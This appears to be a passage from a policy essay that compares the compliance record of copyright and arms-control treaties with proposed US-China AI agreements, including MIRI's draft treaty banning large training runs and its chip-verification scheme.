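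Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs if they had no agreement. The threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because with a deeper cut a country would gain more from cheating than it would lose from retaliation.

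They then looked for treaties that were deep but had little enforcement, and found few. The American-Soviet missile agreement of 1972 froze land-based launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. States made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits those chemicals. In trade, by contrast, enforcement became stronger as the rules became more demanding. A year after TRIPS took effect, they warned that methods that work for easy agreements might not secure compliance with the WTO's new intellectual property rules.

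The Soviet Union and the United States both changed their laws as little as they could when they joined copyright treaties. Costly changes, such as closing Chinese disc factories and restoring older foreign copyrights in the United States, came only when the countries faced possible trade penalties. This suggests that rivals might sign an AI agreement that bans only what neither had planned to do, and then comply with it fully.

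Depth is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. They also concede that changing ideas and prices have produced more cooperation than any enforcement. A government that became frightened of its own AI projects might accept deep limits without much outside pressure. Some agreements that look shallow on paper may have helped change what governments want, an effect that the comparison with an earlier trend can't detect.

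### What kinds of treaty work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on treaties. It reviews 224 studies and statistically combines the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, maritime matters and humanitarian crises had no measurable effect overall. In those fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help.

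It is hard to reason from copyright to AI because copyright has had trade penalties behind it since 1995, which puts it close to the kind of treaty that works, whereas an AI safety agreement would be mainly about security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, also reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Larger negotiating groups also seemed to produce weaker treaties.

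The review left out treaties between only two countries, so it provides little evidence about an AI agreement between the United States and China alone. A finding of no measurable effect can also mean that nobody has studied a treaty well enough. The selection problem affects these studies too, because governments may attach penalties mainly to promises they already intend to keep.

Inspections may still be useful despite the finding on transparency, but detecting a breach helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, the American government knew about or suspected some Japanese breaches but did little, partly because of domestic politics.

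### Security agreements between rivals

Wasil and colleagues examined five security arrangements and concluded that inspections had been vital to the ones that worked. The START treaties between the United States and Russia are the most useful comparison. The first treaty let each side permanently station inspectors outside certain sites of the other, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The 1996 settlement over Chinese disc factories gave American officials no comparable right.

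The first START treaty also made deep cuts, of about 30 percent in missiles and bombers and 40 percent in warheads, according to Downs and colleagues. Rivals have therefore accepted substantial limits on their most dangerous weapons, which no copyright treaty has required. Downs and colleagues hesitate to draw a general lesson, because the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards and its successor may have wanted fewer weapons anyway.

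These agreements have been more fragile than copyright treaties. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the latest of the series, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check on the other as before. Russia stayed in the Berne Convention during the same war.

No major power has ever left the Berne Convention, but the United States has withdrawn from arms control agreements. It left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes in a footnote that the 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow on intermediate-range missiles was of unlimited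 duration. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits.

The United States would probably object to inspections in talks on AI, as it did in 2001 when it rejected a plan to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that a country could still cheat by hiding work in undeclared laboratories, and worried about exposing companies' secrets. AI companies would have at least as much confidential information to protect.

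Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of arms and environmental agreements and considered what would make great powers comply with an AI agreement if none of them could shut down another's data centres. The main reason would be the damage a breach would do to a state's reputation. Copyright gives little support for relying on reputation alone, since Congress has still not repealed the music exemption despite the embarrassment.

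## AI agreement proposals and US-China talks set against the copyright record

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no treaty on AI. They have promised in writing to talk about it, and the US Treasury Secretary says their leaders have also agreed on a rule for military AI.

The oldest promise on AI between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise in their accounts of the meeting, but it came with no means of checking compliance. Neither government had said it wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by making the promise.

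Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The May talks touched on limits for AI, but nobody signed anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 24 September Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

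Two days later both governments had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these as the seventh of eight results. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

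Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. So a government that kept quiet about an accident might not be breaking its commitment. China's first copyright promise to the United States, in 1979, was just as vague, and China agreed to a schedule with dates only in 1992, under the threat of tariffs.

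The US government has also stated a limit on dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not present this as a joint commitment. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. He said that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent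 says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but does not say what the guardrails are.

So both governments have put the nuclear promise, the dialogue and the channel in writing. The rule on military AI comes from Bessent's interview and is not in Xinhua's account of the meeting.

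### A ban on the largest training runs

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The paper concedes that the political will for this does not exist.

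The limits depend on how many arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

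Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which the draft's ban begins. A thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million at that price, would reach that level in 12 days. The draft therefore requires any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

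This is a much deeper commitment than any copyright treaty has required. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have stopped work that companies were already doing.

A technical body would run the system, supervised by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could take new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft calls for nearly every country to join because, by its estimate, the next country would catch up within a couple of years if only these two stopped. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China's claim to the island makes Taiwan's membership awkward. The draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

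### A treaty that allows training under conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting developers train large models under supervision. Developers using more than a set amount of computing would have to pass audits of the model, information security and how the organisation is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

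The March 2025 proposal listed such institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China was not on the list, so the network would have to add a Chinese member before it could supervise both rivals.

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. Some proposals would let only one international laboratory do training runs above a second threshold, and a few would ban the largest runs.

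The two proposals also differ in what would trigger action against a state. MIRI's proposal uses a number, while the conditional treaty relies on a judgement about risk. The copyright record suggests that a number is the better trigger. American officials could count closed disc factories in 1996, but the United States lost its claim over China's criminal thresholds because it could not show what "commercial scale" meant in China.

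A judgement about AI risk would be at least as easy to dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model that lacks a dangerous ability when tested is probably safe in that respect, but showing the ability in a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. It might answer hard biology questions yet be no use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. A government told to pause its leading project could object every time that the test results don't prove danger.

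A limit on the computing used to train a model can be precise, but it doesn't directly measure the model's abilities. MIRI would rather limit those abilities, and its proposal uses computing only because nobody can reliably predict them before training. The proposed ban would catch some harmless large models, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

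### Finding and watching the chips

Verification in the MIRI draft would start with a chip register. Within 120 days, each party would have to find all its larger groups of chips, move them into declared buildings and register their type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A party would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and get the technical body's approval for the move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as scrap and then use them elsewhere.

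The proposal does not rely on either side trusting the other's list. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from insiders. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track than old ones because there are few chip factories.

Inspectors then have to work out what the declared chips are doing. The chips that train new models also run finished ones for customers, and the draft allows that second use. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Chips that could reliably report their own use would make many visits unnecessary, but the technology is at an early stage. According to the paper, an owner could probably evade this reporting if nobody knew where the chips were, for instance by refusing to update their software.

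The research limits are much harder to verify. Each year, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that trend has held, a run at MIRI's limit in late 2026 could produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, delivered about two years' worth at once. If research continued, people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and inspecting data centres would no longer be enough.

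The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work, and proposes monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Research is harder to inspect than chips because a researcher can keep an idea in her head. The agreement also depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing, and the draft warns that it would not survive a different approach that needed far less.

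By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could stop large-scale further training of these models, but not their use. Controlling the use of a dangerous model would need far more intrusive checks, so the proposal would stop development before anyone trains one.

### The features that helped copyright treaties last

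Easy entry terms brought both superpowers into the copyright system. The Soviet Union joined the UCC while it could still choose the weaker 1952 text, and the United States joined Berne with as few changes to its law as it could. MIRI's full agreement has no easy terms, but an appendix proposes reaching it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. The conditional treaty would also begin with steps that governments can take immediately. MIRI also raises the best objection to a gradual start, which is that delay spreads more chips around the world and makes powerful models cheaper to train. The United States took more than thirty years to move from the UCC to Berne, and an AI agreement that tightened at that speed would become strict long after strict terms were needed.

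The Berne Convention reserved its benefits for members, which gave countries whose authors had work to sell abroad a reason to join. Similarly, the MIRI draft would let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. This would give the many countries that have to import their chips a strong reason to join, but a weaker one to China, which is developing its own. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, although he thought its own were probably many years behind. Dodge and Hochberg, sceptics who favour export controls, would say that the United States should use its lead in chips to stay ahead instead of trading it for promises.

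A treaty that reserves a benefit for its members also needs to stop outsiders from getting it indirectly. American publishers once got Berne protection by publishing in London or Toronto while the United States stayed outside the convention. A country without advanced chips can do something similar by renting time on chips in another country's data centre. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department moved against such rentals by Chinese companies in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A treaty that controlled only who owned the chips would still allow them.

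Under the MIRI draft, a state that left would automatically lose its right to the chips. Berne similarly penalized members who left for the UCC, but that penalty mattered only to countries whose authors earned money in Europe. The chip penalty would matter to far more countries, but least to the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. The United States has also already left arms agreements with both Russia and Iran.

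In the copyright record, the threat of retaliation had the clearest effect, both on Chinese disc factories and on the foreign copyrights that Congress restored. The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions, then lets members disrupt a forbidden project by other means. WTO rules don't let a penalty exceed the harm, but the draft sets no such limit. A limit would make little sense when the harm might be the loss of control over a superintelligence, but without one a mistaken accusation could lead to a serious conflict. The conditional treaty lets its network order a pause, which would achieve little unless a state that ignored the order faced consequences.

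Copyright duties lasted partly because states wrote them into national law, which is slow to change. The MIRI draft would require each party to ban large training runs within its borders, and it cites the laws that Congress passed to carry out the treaties on chemical weapons and ozone. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute would probably have lasted longer. Dodge and Hochberg object that Chinese law would not bind Chinese companies if the Communist Party wanted otherwise. Another objection is that governments could abuse the powers such laws give them to monitor training and track researchers. MIRI accepts this risk because it thinks an uncontrolled race would concentrate power much more.

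The AI proposals differ most from the copyright record in private enforcement. Film studios and publishers paid for investigators and lawsuits because piracy cost them money. The MIRI draft relies instead on whistleblowers, whom it would protect and reward, while the conditional treaty relies on auditors. AI companies would have reasons to resist both. The technical body would see all the code and data for a supervised run, and MIRI acknowledges that verification could leak secrets. The draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but they would still remember what they had seen.

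### A banned run, step by step

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, and American analysts notice a warehouse in western China that uses far more electricity than its owner's business should need. The warehouse holds 1,000 unregistered H100 chips. In five weeks at full speed, they have trained a model using 3×10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's limit.

The legal case is simple because the chips should have been in a declared building and the training run was too large. Under Article II, anyone who trains a model outside the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The United States would therefore not have to prove what the project was for, whereas the complaining government in a TRIPS dispute has to prove its case.

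China's next move would depend on who was responsible for the run in the warehouse. A party that discovers a banned run must stop it and report it to the technical body. If a private company had acted alone, China could comply fairly easily, much as it closed pirate disc plants. If the army had ordered the run, the government would have to report its own violation.

The United States would then want an inspection. Under Article III of the draft, the Executive Council must approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus. With only two members on the Council, this seems to let China block an inspection of its own warehouse. A losing state could block a trade ruling in the same way until the WTO reversed the rule in 1995. If the Council made the same change, either power could inspect the other whenever it liked, which both might find hard to accept. Without the change, Washington would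 have to rely on its own intelligence, which it might not want to reveal.

Article I commits the parties to a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures against a suspected project. If the process failed, the United States and its partners could impose sanctions and then try to disable the project. They would decide for themselves whether a breach had occurred, as the United States did in its disputes with China over disc piracy. In a TRIPS case, retaliation can come only after a neutral ruling and a period for compliance.

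Those protections take time. The panel on the American music exemption reported about 20 months after Congress passed the law. A WTO complainant normally has to spend 60 days in consultations before it can ask for a panel, while the warehouse would have finished its model in 35 days.

Remedying a violation would be harder still. A state that loses at the WTO generally has to change its law but owes nothing for past violations. Stopping the Chinese run would not help, because the model would already exist and could be copied onto a few drives. China could delete it in front of inspectors but could not prove that no other copy remained. MIRI foresees that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

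The United States would be in a much better position if it found the warehouse before training began. Under the draft, China would be in breach as soon as it missed the deadline for registering the chips, even if nobody had switched them on. China's 1996 ban on unapproved imports of disc presses worked similarly, because a smuggled press was a violation before it had made any pirate copies.
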